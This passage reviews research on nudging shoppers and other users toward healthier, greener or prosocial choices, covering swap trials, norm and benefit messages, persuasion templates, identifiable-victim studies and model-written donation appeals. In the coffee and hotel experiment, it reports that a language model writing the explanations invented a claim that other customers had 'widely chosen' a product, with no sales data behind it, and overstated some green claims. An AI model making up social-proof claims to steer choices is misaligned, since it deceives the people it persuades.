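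Jansen, van Kleef and Van Loo (2021), in *The use of food swaps to encourage healthier online food choices*, found a stronger result for swaps. They asked 550 Dutch adults to choose a breakfast cereal, a packet of crackers, a muesli bar and a pizza, each from six options. They tested versions of the shop with every combination of three features: a swap offer, Nutri-Score labels (which grade nutrition from A to E), and a green banner stating a descriptive norm, "Dutch consumers more often choose healthy products."

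The four choices together received a nutrition score from −6 to 58, where lower is better. People with none of the features averaged 18.0. Across the versions, swaps lowered the score by 9.6 points and labels by 3.3, and the two effects were additive. The norm had no significant effect, and people who saw only the norm also averaged 18.0.

The experiment tested swaps under close to ideal conditions. The shop removed brands and prices from the packaging, and the substitute was always the healthiest of the six options. A shopper with a favourite cereal and a fixed budget has more reasons to refuse. The conditions were less favourable for the norm message. Only 42% of people shown the banner said they had noticed it, as did 24% of people who were not shown it. The message also didn't tell people which product to choose.

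Schruff-Lim, Van Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of food swap recommendations on dietary choices in an online supermarket*, tested whether swap offers help shoppers who already see nutrition labels. All 428 Dutch participants saw Nutri-Score labels, and swap offers still made the final baskets healthier. People who made only healthy choices, and so never received an offer, were more interested in health and knew the labels better. This suggests that labels are enough for some shoppers and that swaps mainly help others. The healthier baskets also make it less likely that the swaps in Grummon and colleagues' trial contributed nothing, even if the labels accounted for most of the improvement.

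### Which offers people accept

Schruff-Lim and colleagues also compared different kinds of substitute. When someone made an unhealthy choice, the shop suggested similar animal-based products, less similar plant-based ones, or a mixture. The odds of accepting were 2.2 times as high for similar products as for plant-based ones, and 2.8 times as high for the mixture. If 20% of people accepted a plant-based offer, about 36% would accept a similar product and about 41% would accept the mixture.

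A supermarket that wants people to accept a swap should therefore offer the lentils alongside turkey mince rather than alone. But the final baskets were equally healthy whichever kind of swap people saw, possibly because the plant-based swaps did more good when people took them. The difference in benefit could be even larger for carbon, since plants usually have much smaller footprints than meat. An operator that judges its offers only by acceptance rate will end up recommending things that are almost the same as what the shopper chose.

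Strict matching limited what the swaps in Forwood and colleagues' study could achieve. Participants saw about four offers each and typically accepted one, but the energy density of their food did not fall significantly. Even if everyone had accepted every offer, it would have fallen by only 83 kJ per 100 g.

Small price differences seem to matter less than one might expect. In the Israeli experiment, the healthier product cost about $0.56 more on average but was cheaper in about a third of categories. Healthier purchases rose whether or not the healthier product was cheaper, and the prompts had a larger effect than moving it from about $2 more expensive to about $2 cheaper. These results don't show whether shoppers would accept a substitute at twice the price, because Barløse and colleagues deliberately chose alternatives with similar prices. Grummon and colleagues did not match prices and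 think doing so might have raised acceptance, although people in all three of their swap groups spent $1.40 to $2.30 less than the control group.

Forwood and colleagues compared offering a swap as soon as someone selected a product with making all the offers together at checkout. The odds of accepting were 22% higher at selection, equivalent to a rise from 25% to about 29%. They had expected this because they thought people would feel less committed to a product they had only just picked, and so lose less by giving it up. Checkout offers would interrupt the shopper only once, so a supermarket that worries about irritating its customers might prefer them even if acceptance is a few percentage points lower.

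The same trial found that asking for consent made no difference, but it barely tested the idea. The "consent" version told people "Please shop using the website and give us feedback", while the "imposed" version began "Your task is to". Actually letting people switch swap offers on or off might work very differently.

The reason given for a swap has so far had little effect on whether people accept it. According to Scimex's *Suggesting healthier choices to online shoppers may help them cut calories*, a news summary of a UK trial with 713 shoppers, people accepted about one in eight swaps, whether the offer emphasised health, a lower cost or the fact that other people preferred the product. Grummon and colleagues found similar acceptance rates for climate swaps (25%) and health swaps (27%), and the swaps were no more effective for people who cared more about the environment. The climate and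 health arms offered different products, so this is not a clean test of the reasons, but the results suggest that a shop can give a prosocial reason without driving people away.

### From simulated shops to real ones

Seven of the 11 trials that Bentil and colleagues found took place in simulated online shops, and only three in real ones. Simulations are cheap and let researchers control the details, but participants don't have to pay for the food or eat it, which makes choosing easier.

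For *A Randomized Trial Using an Online Grocery Store*, Shin, Xiaoxi and colleagues (2025) ran an online shop in Singapore, where 328 people placed three weekly orders for home delivery. Half used a plain version of the shop. The other half used a version with four extra features, described in Duke-NUS's *Nudges improve food choices and cut calories when shopping for groceries online* (2025): traffic-light labels, healthier products listed first, a pie chart of the basket's nutritional quality, and up to four healthier alternatives at similar prices for each chosen product. Together, the features raised the average basket from a C to a B on the Nutri-Score scale, and the improvement held across all three orders. The effect therefore held for groceries that were actually delivered, but because the features were tested together, the trial cannot show how much of it came from the swaps.

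*Effectiveness of an online food shopping intervention to reduce salt purchases* (Wu and Maganja, 2024) tested swaps on a retailer's own website in Australia. The study gave 185 people with high blood pressure a browser extension called SaltSwitch. For half of them, it only recorded purchases. For the others, it suggested less salty alternatives, showed colour-coded messages about salt and warned about food types that were consistently salty.

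Over 12 weeks, the group with suggestions bought packaged food with 204 mg less sodium per 1,000 kcal than the control group, a fall of about 16% from the starting level. They swapped at least one product in 35% of their shopping sessions and averaged 1.9 swaps in those sessions. Across all sessions, they made about 0.66 swaps per session, almost the same rate as in Grummon and colleagues' simulated shop.

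So shoppers don't necessarily accept fewer swaps in a real shop, but the swaps have a smaller effect on everything they buy and eat. Wu and Maganja estimate that the 16% salt reduction in packaged food amounts to about 5% of an average Australian's salt intake, because people also eat fresh food, restaurant food and salt they add themselves. The researchers detected no change in blood pressure or in the sodium in participants' urine. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because recruitment fell well short of the planned 1,966 participants.

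SaltSwitch's participants were probably also more willing than most. They had a medical reason to eat less salt and could earn up to A$300 in vouchers. Of the 550 people who qualified for a five-week trial run, 365 dropped out or failed it, 135 of them because they never installed the extension. A supermarket that built swaps into its own site wouldn't need shoppers to install anything, but it would offer swaps to many people with no interest in them.

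Barløse and colleagues studied a more ordinary group, about 8,400 customers of an Israeli site that compares supermarket prices. When they bought something in one of the 15 targeted food categories, the prompts raised the share choosing the healthier version from 21% to 25%. Across all shopping trips and all 15 categories, including those a customer never bought from, the share rose only from 4.2% to 5.0%.

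The overall effect was small because most customers did not see a prompt in most categories. Some bought nothing in a category or had already chosen the healthier version. Sometimes the alternative was out of stock, or an ad blocker hid the message. Customers saw prompts in about 9% of cases, and in those cases healthier purchases rose by about 9 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives the overall rise of 0.8 percentage points.

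Simulated trials avoid much of this dilution because researchers choose what people shop for. Koutoukidis and colleagues used a list of ten foods that are major sources of saturated fat, so they expect swaps to have less effect on a normal shop. They also told participants, in one sentence of the consent form, that the study was about reducing saturated fat. An earlier trial of similar swaps in a real online supermarket found a much smaller effect, although it measured fat differently.

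Habits are also hard to change in real shops. SaltSwitch users made about as many switches in the last month as in the first, which suggests that many kept selecting the salty product and then changing it. In Israel, about a third of the improvement came from people adding the healthier product without waiting for a prompt. Roughly a quarter of the overall effect remained in the three months after the prompts stopped.

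Some shoppers may have reacted against the prompts. Barløse and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate who responded most and least. The most responsive quarter tended to shop quickly and buy more junk food than the least responsive, but also showed some interest in eating well. In this group, the prompts were also associated with healthier purchases in other categories. In the least responsive quarter, people who received prompts bought more junk food and saturated fat in other categories and spent longer looking for bargains.

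Barløse and colleagues consider guilt, scepticism and mental overload as explanations. Guilt has some support, because the effect came mainly from people with a history of putting junk food in the basket and taking it out again. Guilt would also fit the rise in negative feelings in Grummon and colleagues' trial. The analysis is exploratory, but a supermarket that counts only accepted swaps would miss the effect.

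*Encouraging healthier grocery purchases online* (2022) reports a three-week experiment in 2017 on the website of Sainsbury's, a large British supermarket chain. Some customers saw banners and recipe ingredient lists with healthier versions of the products shown to others, but the trial did not use swap prompts. One difficulty of running the trial inside a major supermarket was that customers moved around the site in ways the researchers hadn't expected, so few saw the material. Sales of the healthier spaghetti, sauce and cheese went up, but sales of the healthier mince did not. There was little sign that people bought fewer calories overall.

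None of these real-shop trials offered swaps to reduce carbon. *New field trial explores what drives sustainable choices in online grocery shopping* describes a British project, SALIENT Sustained, that aims to field-test ways of encouraging sustainable choices. For now, the best estimate of how many shoppers would swap beef mince for lentils at a website's suggestion comes from people who didn't have to cook what they chose.

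## Telling users that a choice helps others or is common

A recommender can change what it writes about its products without changing the products or their order. A supermarket could label its plant-based mince "Swapping beef for this more than halves the carbon footprint of your bolognese", which is a social-benefit appeal. It could also write "Most shoppers who bought this pasta sauce chose plant-based mince", which is a descriptive norm.

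In the swap trials, changing the reason for an offer had little effect on how many people accepted it. Messages seem to influence people more when they haven't yet made up their minds.

### What the messages might change

A social-benefit appeal could work by changing what shoppers believe about the effects of their choice. Many people don't know how much larger beef's climate footprint is than that of beans or lentils. If the appeal works this way, it should most affect people who care about the climate but didn't know about this difference.

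Telling shoppers that most others buy the plant-based mince changes what they believe about other people, which can affect their choice in three ways. They may conclude that the mince probably tastes all right. They may want to fit in. Or they may have been unwilling to give up beef while everyone else carried on eating it (the public-goods problem again) and feel differently on learning that others have already switched. Only the last reason is prosocial, and the first two could equally lead someone to buy a popular brand of crisps.

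Either message might also simply draw attention to something the shopper would have overlooked. In that case, a plain label should work as well as a persuasive sentence.

### One green attribute, three wordings

Halimeh and colleagues compared plain and persuasive wording in an experiment with 529 people, of whom 262 chose an instant coffee and 267 chose a hotel in Vienna. Each person first picked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool, and ranked them. The recommender then found four products that matched the person's most important features equally well. Only two had a green attribute, which was recyclable or similar packaging for the coffees and an environmental certificate for the hotels. The products had made-up brand names, and nobody saw prices or ratings.

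Every product came with a two-sentence explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions, which differed in the explanations for the two green products.

| Version | What a hotel's explanation might say | Share choosing a green product |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | It has the pool and restaurant you wanted | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | It also has a Green Key certificate | 54% |
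| Framing | Its certificate means that it reduces environmental harm | 69% |
| Descriptive norm | Many guests booking in this area chose it for its certificate | 67% |

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the explanations while people were using the site. Under its prompt, each explanation had to be exactly two sentences and at most 50 words, with one sentence on why the product suited the person and the other on the green attribute. For plain disclosure, the model had to name the attribute "without evaluative language and without explaining it". For framing, it had to bring out the attribute's benefit. For the norm, it had to make a concrete observation about what similar customers had done. It had to define those customers by their situation, such as browsing for instant coffee, and never by their values, such as being eco-conscious.

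Afterwards, the researchers used a model from another company, GPT-5.2, to check all 790 explanations that mentioned a green attribute. It classified 99.4% as using the intended technique and 99.2% as making a green claim that the product's data supported. The six unsupported claims overstated the facts, for example by changing "recyclable packaging" to packaging that "will be recycled". Two researchers checked samples by hand, and their ratings almost always matched the model's.

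However, this audit covered only the claims about packaging and certificates, not the claims about other customers. The prompt gave the model the person's preferences and the product's attributes but no sales data, so the model invented the claim that customers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its packaging. The 67% therefore reflects the effect of an invented norm. A true one might work just as well, but a supermarket could use it only if its sales figures supported it.

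The odds of choosing a green product were 2.4 times as high with framing as with preferences only, and 1.9 times as high with the norm. Both messages also did significantly better than plain disclosure. The two-point gap between the two messages is much too small to show which is more effective. The experiment also does not prove that plain disclosure is useless, because the true share under plain disclosure could be anywhere from about 41% to 65%, given the margin of error.

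People who cared more about nature chose green products more often, but the messages had an effect even after the analysis accounted for this. The results for coffee and hotels were similar.

The green products also carried a visual badge in every version that mentioned sustainability. In a pilot, text without a badge had much weaker effects, so a supermarket that used only the sentences would probably see smaller effects. Plain disclosure barely changed what people chose, even though they saw both a badge and a sentence. Similarly, carbon labels had almost no effect on the average order in the delivery-app experiment.

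### Better opinions, same choices

Plain disclosure did improve people's opinion of the explanations. Halimeh and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how convincing and informative the explanations were about sustainability. The average was 4.0 with preferences only and 5.2 with plain disclosure, not far below the 5.3 for the norm and 5.7 for framing. All three of these groups also found the explanations more helpful for choosing than the preferences-only group did.

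This is partly because two of the three questions in the first measure asked whether the explanations had increased people's awareness or understanding of sustainability. Someone who has just learned that a hotel has a Green Key certificate can truthfully answer yes without caring about it.

The rest may have to do with how people chose between the products. All four fitted their preferences, so they needed some other reason to pick one, and a certificate they had never heard of didn't give them much of one. With framing, they could see why the certificate mattered, and with the norm, they could rely on other people's judgement. People reported that choosing was easier with framing and, to a lesser extent, with the norm, while plain disclosure made no significant difference. But they answered this question after choosing, so the experiment can't show that the easier decision led them to the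 green product.

Attention alone does not explain the results well. People in all three groups were about equally likely to say that the explanations had mentioned sustainability, but only two of the groups chose differently. The measure is crude, though, because people whose explanations never mentioned sustainability still gave an average answer of 4.1 out of 7 when asked whether the explanations had mentioned it.

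Halimeh and colleagues go a little too far in seeing their results as evidence against the idea that information is enough to change behaviour. The experiment may simply show that people respond to a fact when they know what it means. They treat the underlying facts as the same in every version, but the prompt for plain disclosure ruled out any explanation of the attribute, while the prompt for framing required one. Nobody in the experiment saw a line such as "1 kg of CO₂, compared with 10 kg for beef mince", which tells the shopper why the fact matters without using persuasive language.

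If the messages work by helping people choose between options they like equally, they will have much less effect on our shopper, who isn't choosing between four equally attractive kinds of mince. This may be why the reason given for a swap mattered so little in trials where people had already picked a product.

### Cialdini's principles as templates

The norm message relies on what the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls social proof, the tendency to do what others do. Social proof is one of his six principles of influence, which researchers have turned into templates for recommenders. Each template is a sentence that applies one principle and leaves gaps for the product and the user. Gkika and Lekakos (2014) wrote templates for films in *The persuasive role of Explanations in Recommender Systems*. Tran, Polat-Erdeniz and colleagues (2024) wrote them for books, food and cars in *Less is More*,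 to get people to buy less or to buy something healthier or greener. The shopper with the beef mince might see the following:

| Principle | The tendency it relies on | A line for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | "Here's a free bolognese recipe from us. Will you try it with lentils?" |
| Scarcity | Valuing what is running out | "Only 12 packs of plant mince left today." |
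| Authority | Trusting experts | "Climate scientists recommend eating less beef." |
| Commitment | Staying consistent with what one has said | "You told us you want to eat less meat. Swap this for lentils?" |
| Liking | Following people one likes or resembles | "Shoppers who love Italian food, like you, have switched to lentils." |
| Social proof | Doing what most others do | "Most shoppers who bought this sauce chose plant mince." |

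A message reminding a shopper of a goal is honest only if the shopper set that goal, and a message saying that stock is low is honest only if the stock count is accurate.

Gkika and Lekakos asked 148 people how much they wanted to see various films. The system then recommended each person a film they had shown little interest in, and they rated it again with each of the six explanations. All six raised the ratings. Authority ("won 3 Oscars") and social proof (87% of users gave the film four or five stars) raised them most. Nobody rated the film again without an explanation, so some of the increase may have occurred because very low ratings tend to rise the second time, though that would not explain why some explanations raised ratings more than others.

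Tran and colleagues got almost the opposite result for social proof. They asked 158 people, mostly students, to rank the six explanations from 1 (least persuasive) to 6 (most persuasive). For food, authority averaged highest, at 4.5, and social proof lowest, at 2.8. The results for cars were similar. Reciprocity came first for books, but that explanation offered a 25% voucher, which is an incentive rather than a nudge.

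The difference may come from the products. A film's popularity is decent evidence that it's worth watching, but the number of people who bought a small car is weak evidence that small cars are good for a city. The difference may also come from the method, because Tran and colleagues asked people what would persuade them, and people may not notice, or like to admit, how much they follow others. In the coffee and hotel experiment, a norm message did change choices. As with plain disclosure, people's opinions of a message don't reliably predict its effect.

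### A norm for news readers

Norm messages also seemed to work in a small experiment that aimed to get people to read more varied news articles for the good of public debate. In *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis asked 117 people to choose one of four articles on each of three topics (climate, migration and veganism). On each topic, three articles were similar and the fourth, which the researchers wanted people to choose, differed in characteristics such as tone or political perspective.

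The control group, which saw no message, chose it 8.8% of the time. A second group saw feedback beside it about their own reading habits and chose it 14.6% of the time, not a significant increase. A third group saw a norm message, with a picture of joined hands to suggest that society approves of reading widely. They chose it 23.7% of the time, a significant increase.

The researchers had no record of what anyone had read, so the feedback message commented on hypothetical habits. Readers have little reason to believe such a comment from a site they have never used before.

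The effects of the two messages may also be closer than they look. Modre and colleagues compared each message with the control group but did not compare the two messages with each other. A simple test of the nine-point gap between them gives a p-value of about 0.08, the same as for the feedback result that they counted as a failure. Like their tests, this one treats each person's three choices as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

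Even with the norm message, people chose the article slightly less often than if they had picked one of the four at random. The message made an unpopular article about as popular as the average one, which would still be a good result for an unpopular food such as lentils.

### Second-hand jumpers

In *Promoting Green Fashion Consumption Through Digital Nudges in Recommender Systems*, Geninatti Cossatin, Mauro and Ardissono (2024) tested benefit messages in a simulated clothes shop. The 251 participants first chose a new jumper or cardigan without any information about sustainability. The shop then suggested garments of a similar colour and style, and participants could switch or keep their first choice.

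Each participant used three versions of the shop. The first suggested only second-hand clothes and showed the message "you could save money and help the environment with a GREEN choice"; 64% of people ended up with a second-hand garment. The second version's message left out money and described the CO₂ emissions and water use that buying second-hand would avoid. It also gave each garment a label with scores for air, water, workers' well-being and respect for animals, and 67% chose second-hand. The third version kept the message and labels but suggested new clothes as well, and the second-hand share was 50%.

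Every version had a message, so the study can't show how much difference the messages made. Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues compare their results with an estimate, based on Swedish sales figures, that about 35% of clothes purchases are second-hand. But that estimate covers real purchases across a whole market, while their participants were shown second-hand jumpers selected to resemble one they already liked. Some participants also seem to have switched just because they saw something nicer, since 21% in the third version moved from one new garment to another.

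The researchers gave every second-hand garment full marks for air and water, so anyone who switched to second-hand for any reason would tend to improve on those scores. Among people who did so in the third version, 90% chose a garment with a better air score than their original, but only 34% chose one with a better score for workers and 22% one with a better score for animals. Because of the scoring, this is weak evidence that people cared more about the environment than about workers or animals. The gap was much smaller among people who switched to another new garment, where 57% improved on air, 48% on workers and 38% on animals. Those figures are close enough to half that many people may have ignored the scores and chosen by colour, the reason they gave most often.

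### Steering tourists without an appeal

Sometimes a recommendation doesn't need a moral message. The best example is the 2021 field test with Dutch holidaymakers, reported in *Tell Me Where to Go* (Mitas, Badal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned guests at holiday parks in the province of Overijssel to receive plain tips about attractions in either crowded or less-visited areas. The crowded places included Giethoorn, a village of 2,805 people, while the historic cities of Zwolle and Deventer counted as less visited.

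Half the guests got their tips from a map app that showed the promoted attractions in colour and the others in grey. The rest used a WhatsApp chat service, run by software with some human help, that suggested the promoted attractions first. As the paper describes them, the tips promoted places to visit without asking guests to spare the residents of Giethoorn or mentioning where other tourists were going.

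The researchers tracked 155 guests by GPS. Among map users, those who got tips about quieter areas had 88% lower odds of being recorded at the promoted attractions in crowded areas and 1.8 times the odds of being recorded at those in quieter areas. Chat users who got the same tips had twice the odds of being recorded at the attractions in quieter areas, compared with map users who got tips about crowded areas. Their odds of being recorded at the attractions in crowded areas were also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The phones recorded people more often when they were moving, so these figures measure movement around a place rather than time spent there.

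In *Tell Me Where to Go*, guests in the four groups rated their holidays 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10 on average, with no significant difference between groups, but they liked the chat service much more than the map.

The tips probably worked because the guests didn't know the area. Someone who has never heard of Deventer can change their plans when they learn it's worth a visit, and they give up nothing by going. The shopper already knows about lentils, so a plain suggestion adds little information, and an appeal has to overcome a preference for beef.

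### Benefits to strangers and benefits to the user

None of these experiments properly tests whether people respond as strongly to a benefit for strangers as to one for themselves. The framing prompt in the coffee and hotel experiment let the model describe what an attribute meant for "the world, the user, or the future", so the 69% may combine different kinds of appeal. Halimeh and colleagues' published examples are about landfill and the planet, which suggests that benefits to others caused at least some of the effect. One also mentions preserving the planet "for generations to come", so some of the effect may have been emotional.

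In the clothing study, the message about saving money and helping the environment did no better than the one that mentioned only the environment. This is only a hint, because the environment-only message came with labels that might have made up for the missing financial appeal. The American swap trial was not a clean test either, because its climate and health offers were separate.

A proper test would offer everyone the same lentils at the same price and tell each person, at random, either "less saturated fat for you" or "lower emissions for everyone". Existing results don't suggest that prosocial reasons are much weaker than personal ones, but most come from hypothetical choices, in which people give up nothing by picking the option that helps others. The two reasons are more likely to differ in effect when the substitute costs more or tastes worse, because only a benefit to the shopper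 makes up for some of the shopper's own loss.

### When most shoppers buy beef

Norm messages are a problem in the mince example because most people who search for mince presumably buy beef. "Most shoppers chose beef" would be true, but it might encourage people who were about to try the lentils to go back to beef. Inventing a figure that favours lentils would be dishonest and possibly illegal.

The supermarket could look for a group whose behaviour fits the message. Suppose 1,000 people search for mince, and 880 buy beef and 120 buy plant mince. Only 200 of them opened the plant mince page, including all 120 who bought it. The supermarket could then truthfully write "Most shoppers who viewed this bought it", even though 88% of shoppers chose beef. The message would leave many readers with a false belief about what people usually buy. With enough data, the supermarket could find such a group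 for almost any product.

Vague wording has the same effect. The norm messages in the coffee and hotel experiment used phrases such as "many guests" and "widely chosen". In a shop with a million customers, "many" could mean 2% of them.

Messages that cite a narrow group may also be less persuasive. Halimeh and colleagues note that the effect of a norm message depends on how similar people feel to the group, and can reverse when they don't identify with it. "Most vegans choose lentils" is true but unlikely to persuade someone making a beef bolognese.

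A more honest option is to report what people approve of instead of what they do. A survey might find that most customers think people should eat less meat, even though they keep buying it. The news experiment gives this idea some support. Hardly anyone in the control group chose the unusual article, yet participants said they valued diverse news, and a message about that norm raised the article's share of choices. But the message combined claims about behaviour and approval, so the experiment can't show which worked.

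The message should also be specific. The norm banner that failed in the Dutch supermarket trial named no product, whereas the norm messages about coffee and hotels appeared in each product's explanation.

### When the benefit is tiny

Buying one jar of coffee in recyclable packaging does very little for the environment, and nothing if the buyer doesn't recycle the jar. The framing messages still worked about as well for coffee as for hotels. The messages gave no quantities, so people couldn't tell a small benefit from a large one. The experiment did not vary the size of the benefit, so it can't show whether people would respond to it.

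Adding a number helps, but the supermarket must then decide what to compare it with. In the earlier example with invented footprints, replacing the beef mince with plant mince saves 9 kg of CO₂. That is roughly what a petrol car emits in 50 km, and about one four-trillionth of the world's annual emissions. Both are accurate, but the first makes the swap sound worthwhile and the second makes it sound pointless.

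The comparison with the world total is the more misleading of the two, because the harm from 9 kg of CO₂ doesn't shrink when other people emit more. If 100,000 shoppers made the same swap, they would save 900 tonnes. A true norm message might help by showing shoppers that others are contributing too, but none of these experiments combined a norm with a stated benefit.

Leaving the numbers out distorts which products the whole shop promotes. If a warm sentence increases sales of a recyclable jar as easily as sales of lentils, a system that picks messages by response rate will promote whichever products are easiest to praise. The supermarket could avoid this by using the benefit score from its ranking formula to decide which products get a message.

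## Appeals to empathy and other emotions

A supermarket could also try to influence the shopper through feelings. It could put a photo of a calf beside the beef mince, or notice that the shopper sounds tired and suggest a substitute that takes ten minutes to cook. Researchers use the word "empathy" for both, although only the photo is meant to make the shopper feel something for somebody else.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empathetic Conversational Recommender Systems*, define empathy as a system's ability to capture and express emotions. Such a recommender responds to the user's own feelings. It can make users more likely to accept a substitute by choosing one that suits them better, since someone who has just complained about lentils would probably prefer the plant mince, or by suggesting it in a warmer tone. This kind of empathy is not prosocial in itself, because the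 same software could use it to sell more beef.

An empathy appeal, such as the photo of the calf, can make a substitute more acceptable by giving the shopper an unselfish reason to eat something they like less. *Introducing empathy into recommender systems as a tool for promoting social cohesion*, a position paper by Wecker, Kuflik and colleagues, proposes a similar use of empathy. Its recommenders would help people look beyond their own social group by showing them how members of other groups interpret cultural objects. The paper presents this as a design idea and reports no results.

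### From a photo to the basket

An empathy appeal depends on several steps. The shopper first notices a particular beneficiary, such as a calf with a name and a face, and then imagines the calf's situation from its point of view, which psychologists call perspective taking. If that works, they feel concern, meaning they want things to go better for the calf. The concern then has to change what they buy.

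The appeal can fail at any step. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of charitable giving in which people must also think their help will have some impact. A shopper may feel sorry for the calf and still doubt that buying a tin of lentils will help it.

If a recommender suggests replacing the mince in a shopper's basket with lentils, a caption saying "Save Daisy" would be false. The mince comes from an animal that is already dead, and buying lentils can only reduce the number of cattle that farmers raise later. An individual victim of climate harm is even harder to show, because nobody can photograph the person whom 9 kg of CO₂ would have hurt. Charities can make this kind of appeal more easily because they can usually show someone they have helped.

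Concern also seems to lead only weakly to action. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a photo of one child made people feel more but did not make them willing to donate more. Adding mental imagery didn't change this. In another of the paper's experiments, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer stirred more emotion than a plain description of the hospital's work, but people were willing to give less.

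"Unit asking" did raise willingness to donate, without increasing emotion. In this method, people say how much they would give to help one child before they decide how much to give to a whole group. A supermarket could try something similar by asking about one meat-free dinner before suggesting a meat-free week, though this is a guess based on donation research.

### The identifiable-victim effect

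Empathy appeals usually feature one individual because of the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific victim than to anonymous or statistical ones. In 1987, for example, the American public sent more than $700,000 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well.

In real cases like this one, donors also learn a great deal about the child, so we can't tell whether identification itself matters. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tried to separate the effect of identification from that of information. In a laboratory game, people who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs. They gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than when they were about to draw it, even though the number revealed nothing about the person. The researchers then asked for donations towards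 a house for a needy family. People gave more when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected", although neither group learned who the family was.

The best-known evidence comes from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, and others had statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short explanation that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics.

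| | Letter about one girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson cut donations to the girl by about half and barely changed donations to the victims described only by statistics. If shoppers react the same way, a supermarket that explained why it was showing them a photo of a calf would lose most of the photo's effect and gain nothing in return.

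The experiment is weaker evidence about feelings. People who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Small and colleagues point to the correlation between feelings and donations, which was 0.55 among people who read about the girl without the lesson and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other groups. With only about 30 people per group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

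Later attempts to find the effect have mostly failed. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of this experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%.

Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that the effect was strongest for a single victim with a name and a face. When other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, neither a name and photo nor the number of sick children (one or eight) affected how much people offered, how upset they felt or how much sympathy they had. People did offer less when the children were Russian. The money was imaginary and many people offered the $5 maximum, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. *The elusive power of the individual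 victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

A meta-analysis of 41 results found a weak average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when an appeal asked for money and showed a photo of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

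Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects to the statistical method behind the 0.002 estimate. The method averages over several models, including one in which the effect is exactly zero, which can pull the estimate well below the true value. The objection to the estimate seems fair, but the failed replications don't depend on that method. Field experiments have not supported the effect either, according to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*.

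The effect still has a strong reputation, though the evidence for it has weakened. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), which tests for the same tendency in language models, calls it "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics". It may be real in some circumstances, but a supermarket has little reason to expect that naming its calf will make much difference.

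### Concern, guilt and shame

A single photo could make a shopper feel concern, guilt or shame, and these feelings lead to different behaviour. Concern is about the other party, so someone who is concerned about cattle still has a reason to choose lentils after the photo has gone. Guilt is about something the shopper has done or is about to do. Someone who feels guilty wants relief, which they can get by accepting the lentils or by closing the prompt. Shame is about what kind of person the shopper's actions make them. It makes people want to hide, which a shopper can do by using another supermarket.

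Asking shoppers to swap a product is probably more likely to make them feel guilty than asking for a donation. A charity usually asks people to help with a problem they didn't cause, whereas a picture of a calf next to a pack of beef suggests that the shopper is about to do harm. In the 2026 swap trial, guilt and shame rose even though the shop used only grades and offers, without emotional pictures.

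Strong emotion can also turn people against the victim. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined a meta-analysis with new experiments and found that people were more likely to think badly of an innocent victim when the suffering had a strong emotional impact on them. The research concerned human victims, but the equivalent among meat eaters might be deciding that cows don't feel very much.

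### A robot with a flat battery

In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism*, Hang, Ono and Yamada (2021) tried to encourage generosity with a video instead of a request. In the video, two animated robots tidy a meeting room until one runs out of battery, beeps and flashes red. The other comes over and shares its power.

Hang and colleagues varied two features of the video. The helpful act came at either the beginning or the end, and the rest of the video showed dull office work. They expected the act to work better at the end because of the peak-end rule, which holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Some versions included another robot that ignored its colleague and kept working. They expected this second viewpoint to help people reach a better decision.

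After watching the video, 136 people in Japan said how much of an extra 1,000 yen they would give to the robot with the flat battery. Those who saw the helpful act last offered an average of 512 yen, compared with 409 yen for those who saw it first, a statistically significant difference. Adding the selfish robot had no significant effect.

This is weak evidence that a nudge can promote altruism. Every participant watched a version of the video that included the helpful act, so the experiment shows only that the order mattered, not that watching a kind robot makes people kinder. The money was hypothetical, and its recipient was a cartoon robot. Hang and colleagues also didn't measure concern, so participants may only have copied what they had just seen. At most, the result suggests that a message about lentils should end with whoever benefits.

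They started from a list of 23 nudge mechanisms. They shortlisted "suggesting alternatives", which is more or less a swap offer, but dropped it because it wouldn't fit into a video.

### Appeals written by a language model

Language models can now write these appeals, apparently well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity, and could divide a $0.10 bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants did not know which were which.

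| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 students with training in behavioural science | 164 members of the public |
| Share of the bonus per model-written post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of the bonus per human-written post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Model's share of the money donated | 52.7% | 55.3% |

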